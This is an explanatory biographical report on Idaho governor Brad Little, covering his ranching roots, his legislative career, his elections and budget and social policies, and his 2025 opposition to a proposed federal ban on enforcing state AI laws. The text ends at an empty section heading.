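# Brad Little: Idaho rancher, state senator, lieutenant governor and governor

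## How did Brad Little get from an Emmett ranch to the governor's office?

Brad Little, a Republican rancher from the small town of Emmett, has been governor of Idaho since January 2019 and won a third term in November 2026. Before becoming governor, he spent nearly eight years in the state Senate and ten as lieutenant governor. In June 2025, he and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about artificial intelligence.

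### How Idaho fills its offices

Idaho is close to a one-party state. Little's race for reelection against the Democrat Terri Pickens, a lawyer, was over by 12:36 a.m. Eastern time on election night (Associated Press, *Republican Brad Little wins reelection for governor in Idaho*, 2026). He had 56% of the vote with 83% of precincts reporting (Carder, *Brad Little wins third term as Idaho governor*, 2026). Republicans also won every other statewide office (Suppe, *GOP incumbents cruise to victory in statewide races*, 2026). The last Democratic governor, Cecil Andrus, left office in 1995.

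The Republican primary in May usually decides who governs Idaho. In 2018, when Little first won the governorship, about 194,000 people voted in the Republican primary for governor and about 66,000 in the Democratic one, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's election-night count.

Little first reached both the Senate and the lieutenant governorship by appointment. For legislative vacancies, a 1971 Idaho statute, the Legislature's *Legislature — Vacancies, how filled*, gives the departing legislator's party committee in the district 15 days to send the governor three names. The governor then has 15 days to pick one, and if he misses the deadline, the committee chooses among the three. The appointee serves until the next general election, which is never far off because Idaho senators serve two-year terms. The Senate meets for only about three months a year, so senators have time to run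 a ranch.

Idaho's lieutenant governor runs separately from the governor. Under the state constitution, the lieutenant governor presides over the Senate but votes only to break a tie (Idaho Legislature, *Lieutenant governor is president of senate*). The lieutenant governor also becomes acting governor whenever the governor leaves the state or cannot work.

### The ranch

Little's grandfather Andy came from Scotland with $25 and two dogs and walked 22 miles to the sheep ranch of a fellow Scot, Robert Aikman. He probably arrived in 1894, the year given in the governor's campaign biography, Brad Little for Idaho's *Meet Brad Little*. The Gem County Museum's *Andy Little* gives 1884, but it also gives his birth year as 1870 and his age on arrival as 24. Andy took his first 1,200 ewes instead of cash and ran them with the ranch owner's flock. By 1929, according to the museum, he had 100,000 sheep,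 sold a million pounds of wool and employed as many as 400 men, and by 1935 people called him the Idaho Sheep King. In an interview with Fortozo (2023), *The Viewpoint with Brad Little*, his grandson put the flock at up to 200,000 head.

Brad Little was born in February 1954, and his family began moving from sheep to cattle in the early 1960s. He told the Boise television station KIVI, in *Governor Little's rich history in ranching*, that he grew up "a cowboy basically". He said he sheared so badly that the crew preferred to give him the dead sheep. In some summers he spent 50 days on horseback, often driving cattle from Emmett to Cascade.

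Little grew up in a political family. His father, David, was a rancher, a state legislator and one of Idaho's members of the Republican National Committee. At ten, Brad handed out Halloween candy with Barry Goldwater tags. According to an October 2018 Boise State Public Radio profile, he was next to Ronald Reagan at the 1968 Republican convention, when he was 14, and among the delegates four years later. He also interned for the legislature's budget committee while his father and his father's cousin Walt both held seats.

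He earned his degree in agribusiness from the University of Idaho in 1977, according to the Office of the Governor of Idaho's *About Governor Brad Little*, though some accounts give 1976. He had job offers but went back to the ranch, where by his own admission he made a lot of mistakes. He managed the family company, Little Land and Livestock, for almost 30 years. His son David took over as manager in 2009, though Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' biographies, lists Little as an owner or general partner until 2016. By 2018 David was running about 1,000 cattle, according to Territory's *With Conviction to Serve* (2018). By 2023 he and his brother Adam ran the ranch together, mainly as a cow-calf operation, which keeps a breeding herd and sells its calves. During the 2018 primary, Little volunteered that his personal assets were worth between $12 million and $24 million.

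While ranching, Little led the Idaho Wool Growers Association and chaired a national sheep industry committee on public lands. From 1981 to 2001 he sat on the board of the Idaho Association of Commerce and Industry, the state's general business lobby, and served as its chairman. His entry in the *Executive Branch* section of the Idaho Blue Book, the state's official handbook, also lists him as a director of a bank and of the foundation behind High Country News, a magazine about the land and environment of the American West.

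Fortozo asked Little what the ranch had taught him, and he named land use and resource policy, the value of sound infrastructure, how to set a budget, judgment, and how to make a deal. He said he sometimes looks at fellow officials and wonders how good they would be as cattle traders. He was a sitting governor talking to a livestock newspaper, so some of this is what its readers would like to hear, but his earlier posts support part of it. He had worked on public-land policy for the sheep industry and spent 20 years on a business lobby's board, so he knew a good deal about land and bargaining before he had a Senate seat of his own.

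### The Senate

Little first served in the Senate in the 1981 and 1985 sessions, when he stood in for his father, who was ill. He sat on the Finance and Resources committees. The Finance members and their House counterparts form the joint committee that writes the state budget, and the full legislature rarely rejects its proposals, according to the Idaho Blue Book's *Legislative Branch*.

Sixteen years then passed. Little likes to say that he entered politics by accident, which is hard to reconcile with the Goldwater candy, but he does seem to have been reluctant. Ridenbaugh Press' Northwest political commentary *Lieutenant Governor Little* (2009) describes him as perhaps the state's foremost Republican prospect for most of two decades, and says people had begged him for years to run for the legislature. The usual explanation for his not running was the family business.

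In May 2001 Governor Dirk Kempthorne appointed Little to a vacant seat in District 8, which covered part of Gem County, where Emmett is, and several mountain counties to the north. Redistricting then put him in District 11, made up of Gem County and northern Canyon County. He won the 2002 primary there with 72% and the general election with 76%. His closest contest after that was the 2004 primary, which he won with 65% against two opponents.

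Little's Republican colleagues made him majority caucus chair in 2003, less than two years after he joined the Senate. The caucus chair leads meetings of the majority party's senators and is listed after the president pro tempore, majority leader and assistant leader among the Senate's officers. Little held the post until he left the Senate. From 2003 he also sat on the State Affairs, Transportation, and Resources and Environment committees. He voted to cut state spending during the recession of 2003 and also voted for tax increases, which critics on his right still held against him 15 years later.

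Accounts differ on whether Little served four or five terms in the state Senate. The governor's office counts the four he was elected to, in 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2008. The count of five includes his time as an appointee, so in January 2009 the state announced, in the Idaho Transportation Department's *Governor appoints Sen. Brad Little to replace Jim Risch*, that he had just won a fifth term. He served about five weeks of that term.

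### Lieutenant governor

Jim Risch, then lieutenant governor, won a seat in the US Senate in November 2008. He resigned as lieutenant governor on the morning of January 6, 2009 (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2009), and Governor C.L. "Butch" Otter named Little to replace him the same morning.

Otter had interviewed about 30 people for the job and asked each of them who should get it if they did not. According to Russell's *Brad Little named lieutenant governor*, he told reporters that everyone willing to answer named Little. Some had speculated that Otter would use the vacancy to raise the profile of a Republican who could win back a congressional seat from the Democrats, and he acknowledged that he could have done so. But he said he wanted a partner in the job, and he liked that Little would commit to running for it in 2010. He also knew the family, having entered the legislature in 1973 alongside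 Little's father. The Senate confirmed the appointment six days later by unanimous consent.

The lieutenant governor's job was part-time and paid $27,820 a year. Some of it was ceremonial, or nearly so. When Otter had hip surgery in January 2015, Little became acting governor for a few hours, and he told Boise State Public Radio that the perks were the governor's pay and parking spot (*When Idaho's Governor Is In Surgery, Who Is In Charge?*, 2015). Otter had once phoned him on a Sunday from a bridge at the Oregon line, on the way to a rodeo, to tell him he was governor for a bit. But the job also carried real power, and Little had signed bills into law while Otter was away.

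Otter assigned him economic development, trade missions and the vetting of possible appointees. In 2010 Little led a mission to the Basque Country in Spain (Idaho has a large Basque community) and agreed with the Basque president to set up a Basque economic development office in Boise. He joined a state delegation to Mexico and Brazil in 2011. The Idaho Department of Commerce estimated that this trip brought in more than $30 million in sales, though promoting such missions is part of the department's job.

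Little talks most about the Clif Bar deal. In 2013, he helped persuade the California energy bar maker to build a bakery in Twin Falls. La Ganga's 2018 Idaho Statesman profile, *He's been Gov. Otter's longtime No. 2*, described a $90 million plant with about 300 workers. Little drove to Twin Falls for the key meeting on his 35th wedding anniversary. He saw his task as convincing the company that the area had more than dairy cows, so he talked about other local businesses that, like Clif Bar, had employee stock ownership. Don Hall, who led the city council's side of the effort, called Little's part "very instrumental". Ed Miller, Clif Bar's attorney, also credited him with helping to attract the yogurt maker Chobani, whose Twin Falls plant cost $450 million, and Amy's Kitchen, which took over an old Heinz plant in Pocatello. Miller is a close friend of Little's and has held fundraisers for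 him. These accounts don't establish whether the companies would have come without Little, but Hall and Miller were both in a position to see him work.

In the 2014 session Little sponsored Senate Bill 1354, a law against firms known as patent trolls, which accuse other companies of patent infringement in bad faith, hoping they will pay a licensing fee to end the threat. By 2018 Otter also credited him with taking the lead on transportation funding, cyber security and affordable health care.

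Voters kept him in the job twice, with 67.8% in 2010 and 62.8% in 2014.

### The 2018 race

Little announced in June 2016, two years before the election, that he would run for governor. In each of his earlier races, he already held the office he was seeking or, in 2002, its equivalent. Otter endorsed him, as did former governors Risch, Kempthorne and Phil Batt. Their support made him the establishment's candidate, but it also tied him to Otter, and La Ganga found him struggling to explain how he would differ. His best answer was that he was "more apt to dive into the minutiae of governance".

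Little faced two serious rivals in the primary, the businessman Tommy Ahlquist and the congressman Raúl Labrador. Labrador had co-founded the Freedom Caucus, the group of hard-line conservatives in the US House. (He later became Idaho's attorney general, and in that post he too came to oppose federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, on AI. He won another term in November 2026, as Ratliff reported in *Idaho AG Race* (2026).) Governing called the primary "costly and cutthroat", and Boise State Public Radio's *Brad Little Secures GOP Governor Nomination, Russ Fulcher Advances To General Election* (2018) described it as the most expensive race in Idaho's history.

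Little promised to phase in a $350 million state income tax cut and abolish the grocery tax. His office now advertises "record tax relief" under him. He was less of a small-government candidate on schools, telling Boise State Public Radio's *Candidate Conversations 2018* that the state needed full-day kindergarten, reading coaches and summer reading programs so that children could read well by the end of third grade.

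The tax pledges addressed Little's weakest point with conservatives, his record on taxes. Wayne Hoffman, president of the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave him credit for the 2003 spending cuts but complained that "when it came time to raise taxes, he also voted to raise taxes". Others called Little a RINO, a Republican in name only, but Hoffman thought he was neither a liberal nor a strong conservative, and noted that he had visited the foundation's offices and listened.

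Little also moved to the right during the campaign, or at least sounded as if he had. In January 2018 he and Otter signed an executive order to let insurers sell health plans that fell short of the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law of 2010. Little advertised it as "ending Obamacare for many Idahoans". Federal regulators warned that the plans appeared to break the law, and the state was still negotiating when La Ganga wrote in August. One attack ad used what La Ganga called "semi-truths" against Labrador and Ahlquist on immigration, and referred to undocumented workers as "illegals". Miller, the friend and fundraiser, found the attack ads disappointing but thought Little would have lost without them.

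The result was close enough to make that plausible. In the final canvass, the Idaho Secretary of State's *2018 May 15 :: Republican Primary :: Governor :: State of Idaho*, the three leading candidates finished as follows:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Little | 72,672 | 37.3% |
| Raúl Labrador | 63,544 | 32.6% |
| Tommy Ahlquist | 51,109 | 26.2% |

More than six in ten Republican voters chose someone other than Little, who won because they split their votes among his opponents. Labrador carried Canyon County, west of Boise, and Kootenai County in the north. Ahlquist took much of the east, including Bonneville, Bannock and Bingham counties. Little won Ada County, which contains Boise, by 3,131 votes, about a third of his statewide lead, and took 53% in his home county, Gem. He might have won or lost a two-man race against Labrador, since nobody can say how Ahlquist's 51,000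 voters would have voted.

Little won the general election in November more easily. His Democratic opponent, Paulette Jordan, a former state representative and member of the Coeur d'Alene Tribe, would have been the country's first Native American governor. She drew national attention and energized Democrats, but Little beat her by 361,661 votes to 231,081, or 59.8% to 38.2%, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's *November 6, 2018 General Election Results*. On the same ballot, 365,107 Idahoans voted to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. That was about 3,400 more than voted for Little, who as governor would have to carry out an expansion that the legislature had not passed.

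On the night he won, Ridler (2018) reported for the Associated Press, Little immediately said that he would assert Idaho's independence from federal authority.

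## What has he put first as governor?

At Little's inauguration in January 2019, his promise of "pushing back against federal overreach" drew the most applause, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Brad Little Sworn In As 33rd Idaho Governor* (2019). The Idaho Governor's Office's *Brad Little publicly sworn in as 33rd Governor of Idaho* (2019) gives his priorities that day as education, the economy and public confidence in state government. He said his "one lens" for every decision would be whether it gave Idahoans' children and grandchildren the best chance to stay in the state and do well there.

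He still talks about that goal, but the order of his priorities varies with the audience. Ballotpedia's *Brad Little* reports that on the state Republican Party's website he put making Idaho the best place to live and do business first, fighting Mexican drug cartels second and cutting red tape third. That list did not include schools, though he has repeatedly told the legislature that they come first.

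### The January addresses

The State of the State address opens the legislative session each January and presents the governor's proposed budget, so it is a good guide to Little's priorities for the year. Each address comes with a named plan.

Little began his *2024 State of the State and Budget Address* with a list of Idaho's strengths, starting with its standing as the least regulated state. The first item in that year's plan, IDAHO WORKS, was $50 million a year to borrow another $800 million for roads. But he called school buildings "priority number one." He told legislators that raw sewage was seeping into a space under the cafeteria at one school he had visited.

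The next two addresses appear in full in Lords (2025), *Idaho Gov. Brad Little's 2025 State of the State address*, and Lords (2026), *Idaho Gov. Brad Little gives the 2026 State of the State address*. In 2025 Little opened with Donald Trump's election victory, and the first proposal in his KEEPING PROMISES plan was $100 million in tax relief. In 2026 he spent much of the first half on his work with the Trump administration. The first state program he highlighted was Idaho LAUNCH, which helps pay for job training. The first item in his ENDURING IDAHO plan was to adopt Trump's tax cuts in state law. Later he said, "Education will always be my top priority."

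He did not mention AI in his 2025 or 2026 address. In 2025 he asked for more money for cybersecurity, to keep out hackers from China and Russia. In 2026 he came closest when he said Idaho needed adaptable workers because "jobs seem to be changing at lightning speed", but he didn't say what was changing them. His technology worries in 2024 included TikTok, which he had banned in state government, and social media's effect on children, and he raised both without mentioning AI. He had signed the governors' letter on state AI laws before the 2026 address, so he knew the subject when he left it out of that speech, which was largely about a shrinking budget.

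### Regulations

Little's claim to have made Idaho the least regulated state is based mainly on its administrative rules, the detailed requirements agencies write to carry out statutes. In 2020 he created what he calls Zero-Based Regulation through an executive order, which needs no vote of the legislature. The order requires agencies to keep reviewing their rules chapter by chapter, and the legislature later wrote the practice into law.

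In 2026 he told legislators that the state had "cut or streamlined 95 percent of rules and regulations". That figure includes rules that agencies shortened as well as rules they repealed, so it doesn't show how many requirements are gone. He put the savings from the reviews at more than $1 million, which is small for a state government, but the benefit he claims is mostly to businesses and citizens who have fewer rules to follow. The effort has won him attention outside Idaho. He said in 2025 that Elon Musk had posted about it three times in one day.

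He then turned to statutes. The legislature passed a Code Cleanup Act in 2025, and that fall his agencies recommended repealing 145,000 words of state law as outdated, duplicative or unnecessary. After the 2026 session his office reported "steps to clean up state code" but did not say how many of those words the legislature had repealed.

### Taxes

Little has cut the income tax, which was one of his two tax pledges from 2018. By January 2025 Idaho had a lower, flat income tax, with one rate for everyone who owes it, and that year's legislative session brought further income tax relief. It is harder to tell whether the cuts match the $350 million he promised, because the totals he cites combine several kinds of relief over several years. He put the running total at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

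Little promised to abolish the grocery tax. He and the legislature instead increased the rebate that gives residents back some of the tax they pay on food, which lowers the cost to families but falls well short of abolition.

The 2025 session shows how far the legislature will go along with him, and where it goes its own way. In January the Idaho Governor's Office's *Governor Little's KEEPING PROMISES plan keeps Idaho's success going strong* (2025) set out what he wanted. In April the Idaho Governor's Office's *Gov. Little applauds productive 2025 legislative session* (2025) reported that legislators had approved 95% of his plan for education, tax relief and infrastructure. Side by side, the two accounts show some larger differences than that percentage suggests:

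| Item | What Little proposed | What his office reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tax relief | $100 million | More than $400 million |
| School choice | $50 million | $50 million |
| Community and technical college capacity | $25 million | $10 million, for hundreds of extra seats |
| Water projects | $30 million | $30 million, ongoing |
| Wildfire | Over $100 million | Some money, but no ongoing funding for fire suppression |
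| Foster care | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |

Legislators passed four times the tax relief Little had asked for, and he took credit for it. The tax relief made the next budget harder to balance.

### Schools and job training

Little's largest achievement on schools is the facilities law of 2024. Idaho's constitution requires the state to maintain a "general, uniform and thorough" system of public schools, and he argued that crumbling buildings left the state far short of that duty. He proposed $2 billion, or $200 million a year for a decade, according to KTVB's *Idaho governor to deliver State of the State address Monday in Boise*. He also presented the full amount as property tax relief, since state money for buildings spares local property owners the cost.

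The legislature agreed to the full sum within three months of his request. Little signed House Bill 521 on April 2, 2024, according to Ballotpedia, and it provides $2 billion over ten years for school projects across the state. He said the law also gave families income and property tax relief.

In January 2025 Little said that state support for schools had risen 80% since he took office, but a year later he said 70%. He gave no dollar amounts or explanation with either figure, and he told legislators in 2026 that he had spared public schools from that year's cuts. He also said that Idaho had climbed from the bottom ten states to the top ten for starting teacher pay, and that the state was spending seven times as much on literacy programs.

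Little has lost support over school choice. In 2025 he asked for $50 million to expand families' options, provided the program was fair, accountable, aimed at the families who needed it most, and took nothing from public schools. The legislature approved the $50 million. Critics included Becky Sundin Mitchell, the Democrat who ran for state superintendent in 2026, who asked on election night, "Why did we give money away to private education?" The Idaho Education Association, the state's teachers' union, withdrew its endorsement of Little in 2026, though the police and firefighters' unions backed him.

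LAUNCH is the program he promotes most. It pays 80% of the cost of education or training after high school, up to $8,000, if the course leads to a job that Idaho employers need to fill, such as welding, trucking or nursing. More than 12,500 students had applied by January 2024. A year later Little said that two-thirds of students who went on to an Idaho school had used a grant and that community college attendance had risen 15%. He credits LAUNCH with persuading students to enroll who would otherwise never have considered further training. That is probably true of some, but his numbers don't separate them from students who would have enrolled anyway.

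### Water and roads

Water has been a priority for Little, who comes from a ranching family. Much of Idaho's farming depends on the Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer, an underground supply that has been declining for a long time. By January 2024 the legislature had approved more than $1 billion for water projects at Little's request. About half went to local drinking water and wastewater systems, and the rest to modernizing other water works, many of them a century old. In 2025 he won $30 million a year for projects meant to raise the aquifer's level, alongside a new agreement among farmers about how much water each may use.

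He often describes this spending as a defense against federal intervention. He argues that if Idaho does not manage its own water, the federal government may step in, as he said it had in California. In 2024 he made a similar argument for the state paying for its own roads and bridges. At the time, 900 Idaho bridges were in poor condition or had been built before the 1969 moon landing. The 2025 legislature put over $1 billion into transportation, partly by borrowing.

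### The 2026 budget

Little had been warning of tighter budgets for two years. In 2024 he proposed raising spending from the General Fund, the state's main account, by only 2.2%. His office's *Gov. Little's State of the State and Budget Address* (2024) called this the most conservative recommendation since the Great Recession. In 2025, the state's revenue forecast fell by nearly 14% in a few months. Little cited several causes, including weaker sales tax receipts, economic uncertainty, a change in how the legislature made its forecasts and the "historic tax cuts". The television station KIFI's *Gov. Little unveils 'ENDURING IDAHO' plan, calls for 'right-sized' budget* (2026) also tied the lower revenue to years of significant tax cuts.

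In his ENDURING IDAHO plan, Little proposed to balance the 2026 and 2027 budgets without raising taxes or borrowing, through a mix of one-time and permanent cuts. Agencies would renegotiate contracts and delay some initiatives, and the state would draw on cash balances and interest. *Gov. Little rolls out ENDURING IDAHO plan focused on fiscal responsibility* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2026) listed public schools, LAUNCH, water projects and rural health care among the things he meant to protect, though he also wanted to "right-size" funding for online schools.

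He proposed all this while giving up more revenue by adopting the tax cuts in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. States that tie their income tax to the federal one, as Idaho does, must decide whether to follow when Congress changes it. Little did not propose saving money by repealing the Medicaid expansion that voters passed in 2018, and KIVI (2026) found it notable that he did not endorse repeal. He was counting on nearly $1 billion in federal money over five years for rural health care.

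The legislature adopted the plan and followed his recommendations, according to *Gov. Little spotlights priorities in "Enduring Idaho" plan* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2026). It adopted the federal tax cuts, kept the money for LAUNCH and water, added $20 million for road borrowing, and gave state troopers a raise. Programs that address the shortage of doctors received nearly all of the $1 million he had requested. The state covered the increases in school funding required by state law by drawing on its education reserve, which protects classrooms for a year but leaves less for the next shortfall. This is the governor's account, written to present the session as a success, and unlike his office's review of 2025, it mentions no request that the legislature refused.

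### Laws that drew national attention

Little is better known outside Idaho for some of the social legislation he has signed than for any of his budgets.

He has signed several restrictions on abortion. A 2021 law banned the procedure after about six weeks of pregnancy, with exceptions for rape, incest and medical emergencies, and a 2022 law was modeled on one in Texas. In 2023 he signed a bill that makes it a crime, punishable by two to five years in prison, to take a minor to another state for an abortion without her parents' consent. Opponents object that such laws take a medical decision away from the patient. Little called abortion "an absolute tragedy" and said the state should never relent in protecting "the preborn".

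In March 2020 he signed bills barring transgender women and girls from women's sports teams and barring people from changing the sex on their birth certificates. A 2023 law banned puberty blockers, hormone therapy and gender-affirming surgery for anyone under 18, and doctors who break it face up to ten years in prison. Critics say these laws discriminate against transgender people and that the medical ban overrides families and their doctors. Little has defended the sports law as a matter of fairness to women and girls, and the state argued for it before the US Supreme Court in January 2026.

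Little supports capital punishment. In 2023 he signed a law allowing execution by firing squad when lethal injection is unavailable, and in 2025 he signed another that made Idaho the first state to use the firing squad as its main method. Opponents consider firing squads brutal.

The 2021 wolf law is closest to his background as a rancher. It allows the killing of up to 90% of Idaho's estimated 1,500 wolves, down to the minimum of 150 in the state's management plan. Ranchers backed it, and environmental groups objected to killing on that scale.

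### McGeachin and the 2022 election

Little's most public fight in his first term was with his lieutenant governor, Janice McGeachin, a fellow Republican. Governor Butch Otter had appointed Little to that job, but McGeachin won it in a separate election in 2018, so she did not depend on Little for her position.

Little and McGeachin disagreed over COVID-19, including vaccination and testing requirements and his stay-at-home orders. McGeachin twice issued an executive order as acting governor while Little was out of the state on official business, and he rescinded both. Her powers as acting governor ended when he returned, so she could make policy briefly but could not keep it in place.

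McGeachin then ran against him in the Republican primary of May 2022. Little won 52.8% of the vote to her 32.2%, and Ed Humphreys won 11%. Unlike in the 2018 primary, Little had a majority.

In November he won 60.5% of the vote and carried every county except Blaine. The Democrat, Stephen Heidt, took 20.3%, and Ammon Bundy, an anti-government activist running as an independent, took 17.2%, about 18,000 votes fewer than Heidt. Little's next lieutenant governor, Scott Bedke, was easier to work with and toured the state with him to promote LAUNCH.

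### The third term

Trump endorsed Little in June 2025, almost a year before the Republican primary of May 19, 2026. By the end of March, Little had raised $1.9 million, about ten times as much as his main rival, Mark Fitzpatrick, a former police officer and saloon owner. Even with these advantages, Little lost about four in ten primary votes. He won 59% to Fitzpatrick's 28.7%, and six other candidates shared the rest. Turnout was 30.1%, according to East Idaho News' *State of Idaho certifies May 2026 primary election results* (2026).

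His main opponents in the fall were Terri Pickens, the Democrat, and John Stegner, a former justice of the Idaho Supreme Court who ran as an independent. They often sounded alike. Richert (2026) reported in *The governor's race* that at a League of Women Voters forum in Boise on October 6, both called Little too deferential to Trump and too willing to compromise with House Speaker Mike Moyle and other conservatives. They also faulted him on private school choice, public lands and a plan that could bring nuclear waste into Idaho, and said he was too often silent.

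Little was not there to reply. The organizers had set out a chair and a bottle of water for him, and Stegner called him "away without official leave". Little's campaign manager, Joan Vargas, did not answer Richert's question about why Little was skipping debates. She wrote that he had spent eight years traveling the state and talking directly with Idahoans, and was confident of earning a majority's trust.

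Two of the charges have some support in his own speeches and budgets. He named Trump about 15 times in the 2026 address, nearly always with praise, although he had joined the other governors in asking Congress to remove the AI moratorium from Trump's tax bill. He also accepted a 2025 tax cut four times as large as the one he had proposed, then had to cut spending the next year. Little would answer that he wanted lower taxes anyway, and that the schools kept their money.

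Voters were mostly content with him. The latest count is as follows:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Little, Republican | 408,547 | 56.9% |
| Terri Pickens, Democrat | 231,485 | 32.3% |
| John Stegner, independent | 54,860 | 7.6% |
| Paul Sand, Libertarian | 11,568 | 1.6% |
| Pro-Life, Constitution Party | 9,508 | 1.3% |

About two-thirds of voters took part (Pfannenstiel, 2026, *Two-thirds of Idaho voters turned out for 2026 general election*). The state board of canvassers certified the results after an audit, though officials acknowledged long lines in Canyon County and inconsistent ballot design (Luchetta, 2026, *Idaho officials certify election results, review issues*).

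Little's share of the vote was 3.6 points lower than in 2022, but he received about 50,000 more votes. Pickens told Suppe that Stegner had "obviously pulled votes away from me, and maybe a little bit from the governor". If every Stegner voter had chosen Pickens, Little would still have won by more than 122,000 votes. At his election party he said that Idahoans "believe in the direction the state is headed".

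## Why did he oppose a federal ban on state AI laws?

Little's known reasons come from a letter that he and 16 other Republican governors sent to congressional leaders on June 27, 2025. They objected that the 2025 moratorium would stop states for ten years from protecting people against the misuse of AI, when Congress had written no rules of its own. The Office of the Governor of Arkansas' *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory* names Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders as the leader of the effort and lists Little among the "additional signatories". He agreed to the letter, but someone else probably wrote it.

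### What the moratorium would have done

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself or expressly forbid states to enforce certain laws. These are all forms of preemption, and the moratorium was an express ban, as Frazier and Thierer explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025).

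The ban was section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The version that the House passed would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce (Transparency Coalition (2025), in *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*). The bill defined an automated decision system as any program whose score or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision, which would include software that ranks job applicants. States could still have passed such laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought they were unlikely to adopt laws they couldn't enforce (Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State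 Laws*).

Shortly before the vote, the House exempted laws that carry criminal penalties from the ban, partly so that states could keep prosecuting people over AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. States could also have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt, for example by speeding up permits.

Supporters said that general laws, such as those against fraud, would still apply to AI. The text was less clear, because it joined its conditions with "and". On a strict reading, a general law qualified for the exception only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might resolve such doubts in the states' favor.

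The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Senate Republicans then made the ban a condition of federal funding so that it would qualify for a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget. Senators disagreed about how much money states could lose. Reuters reported in Insurance Journal (2025) that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell said the wording still threatened the whole $42 billion federal program for expanding broadband, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

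Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, tried to save the provision by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and performers' voices. He thought he had a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she backed out and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the provision entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after 4 a.m. on July 1, and Cruz voted with the majority (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

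The opposition was less solid than the vote made it look. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to how the drafters fitted the measure to the budget rules, and does not think that nearly all senators were against a ban. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. The governors' influence is also hard to judge, because 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of organizations opposed the moratorium too.

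### What the governors argued

The Republican governors (2025) began by praising the rest of the bill for its tax cuts, welfare changes and border funding. They objected to "one small portion of it", the moratorium. In May, in the week of the House vote, Little and 19 other Republican governors had written to Trump in "strong support" of the bill, according to Dailyfly's *ID Governor Joins Letter to Trump Supporting Bill That Cuts Billions*. The bill already contained the moratorium, which 15 of those 20 governors, including Little, asked Congress to remove five weeks later.

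They gave examples of what states had done. Arkansas had set copyright guidelines for generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), protected people's likenesses, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. Utah required businesses to disclose when someone is dealing with AI. The governors did not cite any Idaho laws, although Idaho had passed three on AI in 2024.

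Some of these examples support the governors' case better than others. Cantwell listed Utah's disclosure law among those the moratorium would have blocked, along with laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. But Arkansas's Act 977 expanded the state's law on child sexual abuse material, and the House had exempted criminal penalties to protect such laws. The governors didn't mention the exemption, or that the Senate's version now worked through funding. They exaggerated when they wrote that the provision "threatens to undo all the work states have done".

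Their objection to waiting for federal rules was stronger. States' protections would lapse for a decade while they waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress", and the bill neither set any rules for AI companies nor required Congress to write them. Congress's record on technology gave them reason to worry. In July 2024 the Senate voted overwhelmingly for a package on children's online safety and privacy, but the House never voted on it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*.

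The governors also thought it wrong for Congress to take away the states' power over AI "without a thoughtful public debate", because they expected AI to change industries, jobs and ways of life. The moratorium was on page 277 of a 1,038-page bill that most people knew for its tax and spending measures.

They ended by asking Congress to let states be "laboratories of democracy", an old phrase meaning that one state can try a policy and others can copy it if it works. The request is consistent with much that Little has said elsewhere, including his inaugural promise to resist federal overreach and his case for Idaho managing its own water. It is harder to reconcile with his pride in running the least regulated state, since the governors were defending states' power to regulate.

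### The case for one national rule

A company that puts an AI model online usually offers it in every state at once, so it has to follow every state's law. Legislators, most of them in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025. Frazier and Thierer pointed to two bills, in New York and Illinois, that would each have imposed separate reporting requirements and outside audits on AI developers. They argued that a large company could absorb the cost, but that it would add up quickly for a startup. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation.

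Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint about unwritten federal rules. In the 1990s Congress limited state regulation of telecommunications and state taxes on internet access without creating a new system to replace them. Online business grew, and general laws on fraud, defective products and civil rights still protected people. By their reasoning, people would still have had legal protection under a moratorium without a federal AI law.

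Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Spokane, Washington, said that if Congress did nothing, it would be "de facto granting the regulation of AI to California". California's market is so large that companies may build their products to suit its rules and sell the same products everywhere. This is a difficulty for the "laboratories" argument, because Idaho would then live with the results of California's experiment without its voters having any say in it.

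Supporters of a national rule also cited competition with China. Trump said investment would not come if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states".

In response to the point about China, the governors agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition and said they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but thought the country should not sacrifice its people's health, safety and prosperity to win. They said much less about the cost of differing laws, asserting without evidence that states had encouraged the industry while protecting consumers.

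A better reply than theirs appears in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), which objected that the moratorium would have overridden state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. Congress could instead preempt state laws only where differences between them do real damage. They probably do the most damage when states regulate how a company builds a model, since it can't easily build a separate one for each state. A ban on making sexual images of real people burdens an honest developer much less, even if its wording varies from state to state.

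### Would a federal standard have satisfied them?

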